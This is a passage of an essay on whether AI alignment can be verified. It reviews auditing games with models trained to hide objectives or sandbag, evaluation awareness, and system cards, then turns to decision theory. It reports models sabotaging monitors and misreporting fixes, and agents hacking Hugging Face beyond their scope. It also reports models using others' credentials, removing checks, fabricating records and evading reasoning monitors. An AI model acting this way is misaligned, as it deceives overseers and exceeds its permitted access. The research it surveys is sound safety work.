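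*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows how to turn any logical formula into an AI policy that is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of its inputs. One bad combination is enough to prove such a policy unsafe, but proving it safe may require trying essentially every combination. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 2×10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Checking whether such a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists doubt that there is a fast method for problems of this kind, though nobody has proved that one is impossible.

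Yao's abstract extends the result to "non-zero error tolerances", but the theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest error rate a faulty policy could have. With 300 binary inputs and every combination equally likely, that rate is one failure in 2×10^90. Yao also argues that verifying a practical standard, such as one failure in a billion, becomes intractable for any sufficiently complex system. This seems backwards, because the intractable range in Yao's formula shrinks as systems get more complex. About 3 billion randomly chosen tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion.

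A computer could run that many tests, but the model would have to behave the same way in them as in real use, and evaluation awareness may prevent that. Yao also makes the fair point that a powerful misaligned AI would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail, so a low average failure rate might not protect anyone.

According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), Ayushi Agarwal has shown that whether a system has a given alignment property over all its inputs is undecidable for designs that can run any program. The same problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, in which information passes through once from input to output, which again means that no fast general method is known. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that for networks built from ReLUs, a common and simple kind of artificial neuron, verification is easy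 for the narrowest and widest networks but already hard for some that are still extremely narrow.

| Systems covered | Difficulty of verifying them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary programs | Undecidable | Alfonseca and colleagues |
| Designs that can run any program | Undecidable | Agarwal, as reported by Großmann |
| Feed-forward networks | NP-hard | Agarwal, as reported by Großmann |
| ReLU networks of any width | NP-complete | *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* |
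| Policies that can encode any logical formula | coNP-complete, if they must be perfectly safe | Yao |

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) combines the two kinds of obstacle. For highly capable AI, no general checker can be infallible, complete and fast enough to use. But developers may not need all three. A fast checker that never approved a misaligned system could reject most aligned ones because it couldn't analyze them, and it would still be good enough if it approved one system worth having.

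### One system designed to be checked

All these theorems concern the worst case in some large class of systems, but a developer has to verify only one system and can choose which one to build.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always meet a given standard. They propose starting with a small set of components that provably meet the standard and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Any system built this way also meets the standard, and there are infinitely many such systems. The undecidability result doesn't rule this out, because developers never have to check an arbitrary program.

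An ordinary feed-forward network always finishes running because each layer does a fixed amount of calculation. A checker could therefore try every possible input, which makes alignment decidable for these networks. Trying them all would still be hopeless in practice, because a 1,000-character message takes up about 8,000 bits, which allows about 2^8,000 possible messages of that length.

Melo and colleagues suggest a filter instead. A separate program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default, so the combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects. If the output should be a probability, the judge only has to check that it lies between 0 and 1. If the output is a plan for the economy or the code for a new AI, the judge has to detect every harmful plan or program, and writing such a judge would be most of the alignment problem.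 Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

The theorems do not rule out a superintelligence that people could verify, but nobody has shown how to build one. Engineers use formal proofs for tasks such as train scheduling, where they can write down what the software must never do. AI companies, by contrast, mostly train a system first and then try to find out what they have made.

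### Aligned with what?

Melo and colleagues assume that somebody can supply the judge. Großmann, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, doubts that there is a fixed standard for it to apply. People disagree about what an AI should do. Even when they agree, developers can't observe people's intentions directly or foresee all the consequences of an action. Values also change over time, and AI may help to change them. If daily use gradually led people to accept more independence for AIs, a system could be judged aligned partly because it had changed the opinions of the people judging it.

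Waiting to see an AI's results doesn't settle whether it is aligned. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have been doing what people wanted. If language models later caused severe harm, anyone judging by results would have to call the same act misaligned, and later events could change that judgment again. He concludes that a testable claim of alignment needs a target that people fix in advance.

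One proposal is to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, so that nobody has to decide which values are correct. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but thinks it moves the problem to deciding what counts as fair.

Großmann's objection is strongest against the full definition of alignment, which requires that humans find the system acceptable. It is much weaker if the aim is to avoid catastrophe. People who disagree about free speech or the family mostly agree that an AI shouldn't kill them, seize power or resist being switched off. Developers could try to verify that an AI won't do these things without settling the rest of ethics, and Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions. Some hard cases would remain, such as an AI that persuaded voters to hand it power.

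A ban has a milder version of the same problem, but inspectors at least know what to look for, because the treaty sets a limit in FLOP. Nobody has found a similarly simple measure of alignment.

### Unproven, unprovable or too late

"We can't verify alignment" can mean several things, and the evidence for them is very different.

Nobody has proved that a superintelligence would be aligned, but people sensibly rely on many things without proof. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests. On this approach, the 0.1% of cases that a model fails are more informative than the 99.9% that it passes. A claim that survives such tests could earn a good deal of confidence. But developers can't safely run the most severe test of a superintelligence, which is to give it real power.

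Alignment is also unprovable in general, meaning that no practical method can correctly judge the alignment of every possible system. This would be true even if a company had a valid proof for the one system it wanted to use. Compliance with a ban can't be proved in general either, but governments have still found treaties worth signing.

The argument for a ban relies on the claim that developers won't have good enough evidence of alignment by the time they can build a superintelligence. No theorem establishes this. It depends on how quickly AI improves, how quickly people learn to understand it, and how long companies are prepared to wait. Cold Takes put the chance of achieving basic mind-reading of AIs at around 50% if transformative AI was less than a decade away, and expected success if there were several decades, though this was only one writer's rough guess. If companies build a superintelligence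 in the next few years, they may well have to decide whether to trust it without knowing whether it is aligned. But if a ban delayed them for several decades, there would be much less reason to assume that they still couldn't find out.

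## What tests of current AI models reveal about their alignment

Developers' record doesn't show how good they are at finding misalignment, because nobody can count the faults that everyone missed. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Each team can take this test only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to AI agents, which could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its internals.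 A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this test while developing them.

### Searching 56 models for hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with planted faults. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Some models learned the behaviour from thousands of conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method or a harsher one that also penalised confessions.

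The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper AI to write many varied scraps of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. With the best tool, the agent found 86.6% of them in models that had learned them from documents and had the milder training against confession. In models that had learned them from conversations and had the harsher training, the agent found 22.2% on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a real misaligned model.

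The table applies Bayes' rule to these detection rates, assuming that a model has a 50% prior probability of a hidden fault and that a faultless model always passes.

| Audit | Planted behaviours found | Chance of a hidden fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 12% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 30% |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 39% |
| Average of all tools, hardest models | 22.2% | 44% |

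A clean result in the last row is very weak evidence that a model has no fault. Even the better rows overstate how well a real audit would work, because the agent knew that there was something to find and wasn't penalized for guessing wrong nine times. A real auditor doesn't know whether the model has a fault and has to decide when to stop looking.

### False alarms and saboteurs

Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true abilities in a test, for instance to look less dangerous than it is. For the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two underperformed in some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

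A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still got three of the five models wrong. Five models are far too few to give a reliable error rate, but a determined attempt by specialists still did worse than chance.

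In the same game, training the sandbaggers on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the method was a poor way to detect sandbagging, but a developer could still use it to remove any sandbagging without knowing whether it was there. Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging tied to a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

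In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether the company's usual pre-release checks would catch a model that was working against it. They trained three saboteurs, but did not train them to hide, and mixed them with two normal models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were which, and he got all five right.

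Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This problem takes fairly little effort to fix, but a company that automates its audits to save time could easily overlook it.

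One saboteur model, asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, deleted the lists of warning signs that the program searched for and reported that the service was fixed. Another refused an unauthorised request to release a model. A test of its actions alone would have wrongly counted the refusal as good behaviour. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that, if the request was a test, refusing might win it more freedom later.

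### Planted faults and natural ones

None of these figures estimates how much real misalignment developers catch. Planted faults may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model.

Planted faults may also be harder to find than faults a model develops by itself. A model that developed a bad habit by itself might reason about it in writing, where auditors could read it. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their sandbaggers to underperform, so there was no such reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) supports the idea that such reasoning helps auditors. When auditors could only question a model, they did better against models that mentioned their planted bias more often in their written reasoning, with a correlation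 of 0.79.

It isn't clear which effect is larger. Still, the games give researchers a detection rate under known conditions, and nobody has published one for covert data centres. Governments could test a ban's inspections in the same way, by hiding a few hundred chips in a willing country and sending inspectors to look for them.

### Looking inside the models

Interpretability tools, which don't rely on a model's behaviour, have a mixed record so far. Bricken and colleagues found that these tools and a search of the training data were key to winning the Marks game. In AuditBench, such tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, but made the results slightly worse with the harsher training.

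One such tool pushes a model's internal state towards honesty. It reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because models often reported faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

These tools seem most useful for suggesting where to look. In one group of models, an agent using ordinary chat found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. With a tool that breaks internal activity down into recognisable concepts, it found the bias in 8 of 16. The tool picked out several concepts related to AI governance, and the agent asked more questions about AI policy. In another case, the same tool picked out concepts related to programming contests, a strong clue because the model's fault was faking solutions to programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

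In the British game, detectors trained to recognise deception inside a model correctly flagged one model that was deliberately underperforming, but they also reacted to double negatives in the honest models.

Interpretability can also rule out innocent explanations for a model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) also covers Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of its internals suggests that it represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out, so a misunderstanding of what was allowed probably doesn't explain them.

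### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make the results of all these methods misleading. In September 2025, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

Later figures are much higher, although they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models would respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model. They also wrote this, mistakenly, in 4.6–23.5% of the cases from real use.

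The newest system cards don't suggest that evaluation awareness is going away. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI reports more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than in GPT-6 Astra. He adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. Counts based on what models write will miss such cases. Different measures of awareness can also disagree. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz describes one measure by which this Anthropic model voiced more awareness than its recent predecessors, while Anthropic's automated auditing tool indicated the opposite. The company seemed confident that the tool was wrong.

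People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Großmann cites some evidence for this from an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often in safety tests.

In Hsu and Arnesen's study, though, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. When it guessed correctly that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of them. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to treat an awareness figure as the share of passes that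 are false.

A clean audit loses most of its value if misaligned models recognise it and behave well throughout. Suppose that 80% of them do, and that auditors catch 58% of the rest. The overall detection rate is then 0.2 × 0.58, or about 12%. Someone who initially thought a model was 50% likely to be misaligned should still think it 47% likely after a clean audit, compared with 30% if no misaligned models exploited the audit in this way. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true share. Most of the models in OpenAI's study recognised that they were being tested, but to exploit a test, a model must also change its behaviour in response.

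More realistic tests would help. OpenAI runs simulations based on real, anonymised conversations, but models can still detect these if a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers.

### One model withheld and one attack

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests found the problem before the public could use the model, and the company acted on it at some commercial cost. This case is evidence against the claim that developers can't detect misalignment at all.

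In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Großmann recounts that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and called it a "misalignment incident". Agents recognised that nobody intended them to carry out the attack and took part anyway. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and concluded that they should continue.

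The people running that test wanted to measure the agents' capabilities, and learned how the agents would use them from the agents' attack on a real company. Testing a single agent might not have revealed the problem either, since this agent cited the others' behaviour as a reason for joining in.

One success and one failure do not show how often developers succeed. Companies know about the misaligned models they catch and those that cause visible trouble, but not about any that pass their tests and have not yet caused trouble. In both cases, the models' faults were fairly easy to recognise once somebody looked. The agent at Hugging Face, for example, wrote down that it was exceeding its instructions.

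OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Infobae reports that in the audits, models used other people's credentials to finish tasks, removed checks that slowed them down and fabricated records without telling the user. During internal use, an agent told not to send Slack messages applied the instruction to monitoring notifications as well and turned off security alerts, though it may have honestly misread the instruction.

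Auditors who try hard to provoke bad behaviour can show that a fault exists, but not how common it is in ordinary use. Monitoring gives a better idea of that, but only after the model is deployed.

### What developers claim and who has checked

Anthropic rates each major model for alignment risk. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz reported that the November rating for Mythos 5.2 was "low" and tentatively agreed with it. He also complained that decisions about Anthropic's risk categories are still "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. A rating of "very low"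 is therefore an opinion informed by evidence rather than a measured probability.

Risk can also rise while still being rated low. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.8 "very low", but higher than the risk from the models it had made before Mythos Preview.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, praises the card's honesty but objects that many of the evaluators are AIs from the same family as the model they assess. If the evaluators share the model's assumptions, they may agree with each other and all be wrong. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. It considers some of the card's conclusions too confident but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

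The last objection, about written reasoning, also applies to OpenAI, which acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. This is bad news because written reasoning exposed one of Anthropic's saboteurs and explained the attack on Hugging Face. Mowshowitz thinks a monitor that sees both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, though GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The similar scores are less reassuring if the newer model is better at recognising the tests.

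Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A company that hopes to use such a model to help align the model's successors would need to know why it underperforms.

Outside organisations have only begun to check these claims with inside access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study the models' internals.

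Apollo's project is the most relevant to hidden misalignment. A team of six will spend four months assessing four claims, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not provoke attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

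These claims are narrow enough for somebody to refute. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise to give them the same access as employees. Even if the assessors had full access, honest staff could still be wrong about their own model.

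### Models that people can still correct

People can retrain, withhold or switch off a current model when they find a fault in it, which makes the experiments possible. Anthropic could train a model to sabotage its work because failing to detect the sabotage would not have been a disaster. OpenAI could compare its tests with real use because it already had records of that use. For a superintelligence, such records would exist only after somebody had taken the risk of using it.

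Bad results from today's models are better evidence about a superintelligence than good results are. If auditors often can't find a planted bias in a model much less capable than themselves, they have little reason to expect to find a well-hidden fault in a superintelligence. Good results are harder to extrapolate, partly because no test can include a real chance to take over. Treutlein and colleagues suggest making their auditing game more demanding by using subtler sabotage, models trained to hide their misalignment, and models that recognise an audit. A misaligned superintelligence would probably be good at all three.

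Developers could still learn a lot from models they can correct. Before each release, they could write down what their tests predict about the model's behaviour in use, and later count how often they were wrong. They could also refuse to trust a clean audit until the same auditors had found most of a set of planted faults, including the hardest ones. These error and detection rates could go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers would have to keep measuring them, though. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

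## Whether success that cannot be verified should be given a lower probability

Suppose developers have run every audit they can, allowed for the faults that audits miss, and concluded that a planned superintelligence has a 50% chance of being aligned. Someone who accepts the usual argument for a ban would lower that figure again, because nobody can verify whether the superintelligence is aligned.

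A coin tossed in a sealed box shows why this second cut needs a justification. If the coin is fair, the chance of heads is one half, even if nobody ever opens the box. Cutting heads to 40% because of the box would raise tails to 60%, although tails is just as hard to check. Cutting both to 40% would be worse. Someone who bet on those numbers would sell two tickets for 40 cents each, one paying $1 on heads and the other paying $1 on tails. They would collect 80 cents and have to pay out $1 however the coin landed.

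As with the coin, giving a lower probability to a system being aligned means giving a higher one to its being misaligned, and the difficulty of checking is not in itself evidence of misalignment.

The difficulty of verifying alignment affects how much a test result is worth, but Bayes' rule already accounts for this. A test that 90% of misaligned systems pass can raise confidence in alignment from 50% to at most about 53%, and the increase is that small because the test is weak. The double-counting objection is that lowering the figure again, say to 40%, because the test was weak counts the same weakness twice.

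*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that a 50% estimate based on shakier reasoning should get less weight than a solid one, even if whoever made the shaky estimate has already tried to adjust for its weakness.

Two estimates of 50% can differ in how stable they are. Suppose one coin is fair and another could have any bias, all equally likely. Each has a one-half chance of landing heads on the first toss. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads is still one-half for the fair coin but has risen to 11/12 for the other. The estimate for the second coin is less stable, and further evidence is worth more to anyone who holds it. But for a single bet at even odds on the first toss, neither coin is better.

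A shaky probability estimate deserves less confidence, but shakiness alone is not a reason to lower the probability. Discounting unverifiable success requires a further reason to think it is less likely, or worth less, than verifiable success.

### Faults that people can repair

The most convincing reason is that people can repair the faults they find. Let p be the chance that a project works at the first attempt, d the chance that people find a fault in time if there is one, and r the chance that they then put it right. With one round of repair:

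chance of success = p + (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose two projects each have a 50% chance of working at the first attempt and a 70% chance of being repaired if a fault is found. If people would find 80% of faults in the first project, its chance of success is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 78%. If they would find only 10% in the second, its chance is 53.5%. The second project deserves a much lower probability because it is harder to verify.

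This does not lower the 50%, though, which describes the first attempt. Both projects improve on it. A forecaster who started from the success rate of ordinary software, where programmers fix faults for years after release, needs to cut the estimate, but one who already assumed that nobody will get to repair a superintelligence has no reason to cut it again.

Finding a fault helps only if developers can still act on it. OpenAI could still withhold GPT-6.1 Astra when it found the model's faults. If a superintelligence had already taken control, r would be close to zero, and even perfect evidence of its misalignment would add almost nothing to the chance of success. Developers may also overestimate r if they count a model as repaired when they have only trained away the symptoms.

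Feedback helps a ban only if governments act on it. By Gan's figures, two rivals would have about a 49% chance of discovering a violation in time on the first day of a pause, even with the most monitoring they would pay for. If they stopped half of the projects they discovered, the chance of both discovering and stopping a violation (d × r) would be only about 0.25.

Feedback can reduce the chance of success if a false alarm leads a government to abandon a ban that was working. But governments can also use feedback to repair a ban's rules, as they did with nuclear safeguards after Iraq, and can keep doing so as long as no covert project has succeeded. Developers lose the chance to repair their methods once they release a misaligned superintelligence. Feedback is therefore a legitimate reason to give the ban route some extra probability, and how much depends on how well governments would respond.

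### Forecasters without feedback

Feedback also makes people better at estimating. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree, but after several years they mostly agreed on two conditions. The expert's field must offer reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

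Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Kahneman's early job assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army did not meet them. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right.

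By these conditions, nobody is an expert on whether a superintelligence would be aligned. AI researchers learn within days or weeks whether a change has made a model better at programming, and many are very good at predicting this, but no one has ever learned whether a forecast about a superintelligence was right. Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. They warn that it encourages overconfidence, because neither the professionals nor their audience can easily tell where the skill stops.

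Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Developers risk a similar mistake if they train a model until it passes their alignment tests and then take the pass as confirmation of their methods.

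Supporters of a ban can't claim much more expertise. Predicting whether the United States and China would agree to a ban and keep it for decades requires a long-term political forecast, which Kahneman and Klein treat as close to hopeless. They cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated and experienced experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. No government has tried a ban of this kind, so nobody has had feedback on forecasts of whether one would be adopted or would last. Inspectors could provide feedback on compliance, but only after governments had signed.

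Even inspectors would be more reliable at some tasks than others. Kahneman and Klein report an earlier review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by whether experience had produced real skill. Photo interpreters were among those who did well and intelligence analysts among those who did badly. Auditors appeared on both lists, and may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A ban would need all of these skills. Recognising a large data centre from above and checking a declared stock of chips resemble the tasks people do well, but judging from scraps of intelligence whether a state has a secret programme does not.

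Replacing the experts with a statistical formula would help less here than it does elsewhere. In a survey of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas did better than human judges in 63, roughly as well in 65 and worse in 8. But a useful formula needs many similar past cases and a measurable outcome. There are at best a few dozen arms agreements to learn from, and no one has built a superintelligence.

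Forecasters who get no feedback can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Their estimates therefore deserve less confidence, but the probability of unverifiable success could be higher or lower than they think.

### The optimizer's curse

The errors do lean towards optimism when somebody compares several options and picks the best-looking one. Smith and Winkler explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose each estimate equals the option's true value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The highest estimate may belong to the best option, but it may also belong to the one with the largest positive error. On average, the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate, even though no individual estimate was biased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) finds the same pattern in slow supermarket queues and in second dates that are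 less exciting than the first.

If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard error of one unit, the option with the highest estimate will seem to be worth 0.85 units on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. With true values one unit apart, it averages 0.54 units, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values three units apart, it averages 0.07 units, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these corrected figures after a reader noticed an error in the original article, which had given an overestimate of 0.22 units for true values one unit apart.

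A company that tries dozens of alignment methods and trusts the most promising one should expect to be disappointed. A public that lets companies decide when to build a superintelligence should expect the same, because the first company to build one will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate of how safe its system is. A diplomat who compares several draft treaties and picks the one that looks most enforceable should also expect to be disappointed.

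The curse also applies to the choice between the two routes. It inflates the estimate for whichever route looks better, so it is not always a reason to lower the estimate for alignment. When alignment looks better, it will be overrated by more if its estimates have larger errors. When the ban looks better, people have probably overrated the ban, though perhaps by less.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

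The remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what someone would have believed before making the estimate. When both the prior and the errors follow a bell curve, the standard formula is:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out values are. A very noisy estimate has a large error variance, so w is small and the adjusted figure stays close to the prior.

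Suppose the prior for some plan's chance of success is 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a forecaster who has had plenty of feedback makes errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the weight on the forecast, w, is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If a forecaster without feedback makes errors with a standard deviation of 20 points, w is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. Probabilities don't follow a bell curve exactly, since they can't go below 0% or above 100%, but the approximation is good enough to show the effect.

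| Forecaster's estimate | Adjusted, with good feedback | Adjusted, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 48% |
| 10% | 16% | 34% |

The lack of feedback lowers the optimist's estimate from 80% to 48%, as supporters of a discount would expect, but it also raises the pessimist's from 10% to 34%. Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance and says that nobody can estimate it reliably should also doubt their own 10% figure. The same is true of someone who is sure that no ban could ever work.

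A pessimist can reply that 40% is the wrong prior. If AI systems made by current methods are nearly always misaligned once they become powerful enough, the prior might be 5%. With the same small weight on the forecaster's estimate, the optimist's 80% falls to 20% and the pessimist's 10% falls only to 6%. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the evidence for the 5%. The low prior comes from a belief about how AI systems turn out, and would be just as justified if people could verify alignment easily.

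One way to choose a prior is to estimate it from similar cases, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's article used this method, as did a 2007 article on the same problem that the post's author co-wrote. For a ban, the similar cases are arms treaties. There are few of them, and their records vary widely, from the strongest nuclear agreements to the Biological Weapons Convention. For a superintelligence, the only candidates are weaker AI systems and other new technologies, and people disagree about whether these are similar enough to count. The prior for a ban is therefore somewhat firmer, though not necessarily higher.

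Shrinkage also explains a common intuition about evidence. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) defends a preference for strong evidence over a high apparent expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability. A charity with a very high estimate based on weak evidence may well do less good than one with a modest, well-supported estimate. But properly shrinking the first estimate already accounts for its weak evidence, so lowering it again for the same reason would be double counting.

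### A preference for known odds

Some people would avoid the shakier option even if its probability were the same. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known example of this preference in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow, but nobody knows how many are of each color. Someone will draw one ball, and a player can choose among four bets, each with a prize of $10.

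| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| B | Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| C | Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| D | Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person could prefer A to B and D to C, because A and D have known odds. No set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black is more likely than red, but preferring D to C implies the opposite, because yellow wins in both C and D. Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

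Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does explain the choices. The player considers every probability P in a set C of plausible ones, works out an option's expected payoff under each, and values the option at the lowest:

V(f) = the minimum of E_P[v(f)] over all P in C

Here f is the option and v(f) is its payoff in each case. The rule is called maxmin because the player chooses the option with the highest minimum. In the table, A beats B and D beats C, as Ellsberg suggested.

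Now suppose that the plausible range for the probability of success is 10–80% for alignment and 35–55% for a ban. Both ranges have a midpoint of 45%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that success is worth the same on either route. Under maxmin, the ban is better because its lowest plausible probability is 35%, compared with 10% for alignment. This looks like the discount supporters of the ban have in mind.

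But the rule hasn't lowered the probability of alignment to 10%. If it had, misalignment would be 90% likely, yet a maxmin player would value a bet on misalignment at only 20%, the lowest figure in the player's range. The 10% and the 20% add up to 30%, so they can't be the probabilities of two outcomes when one of them must happen. They express how much a cautious person would give for each bet. Ambiguity aversion is a reason to value an option less, but it is not a reason to consider failure more likely.

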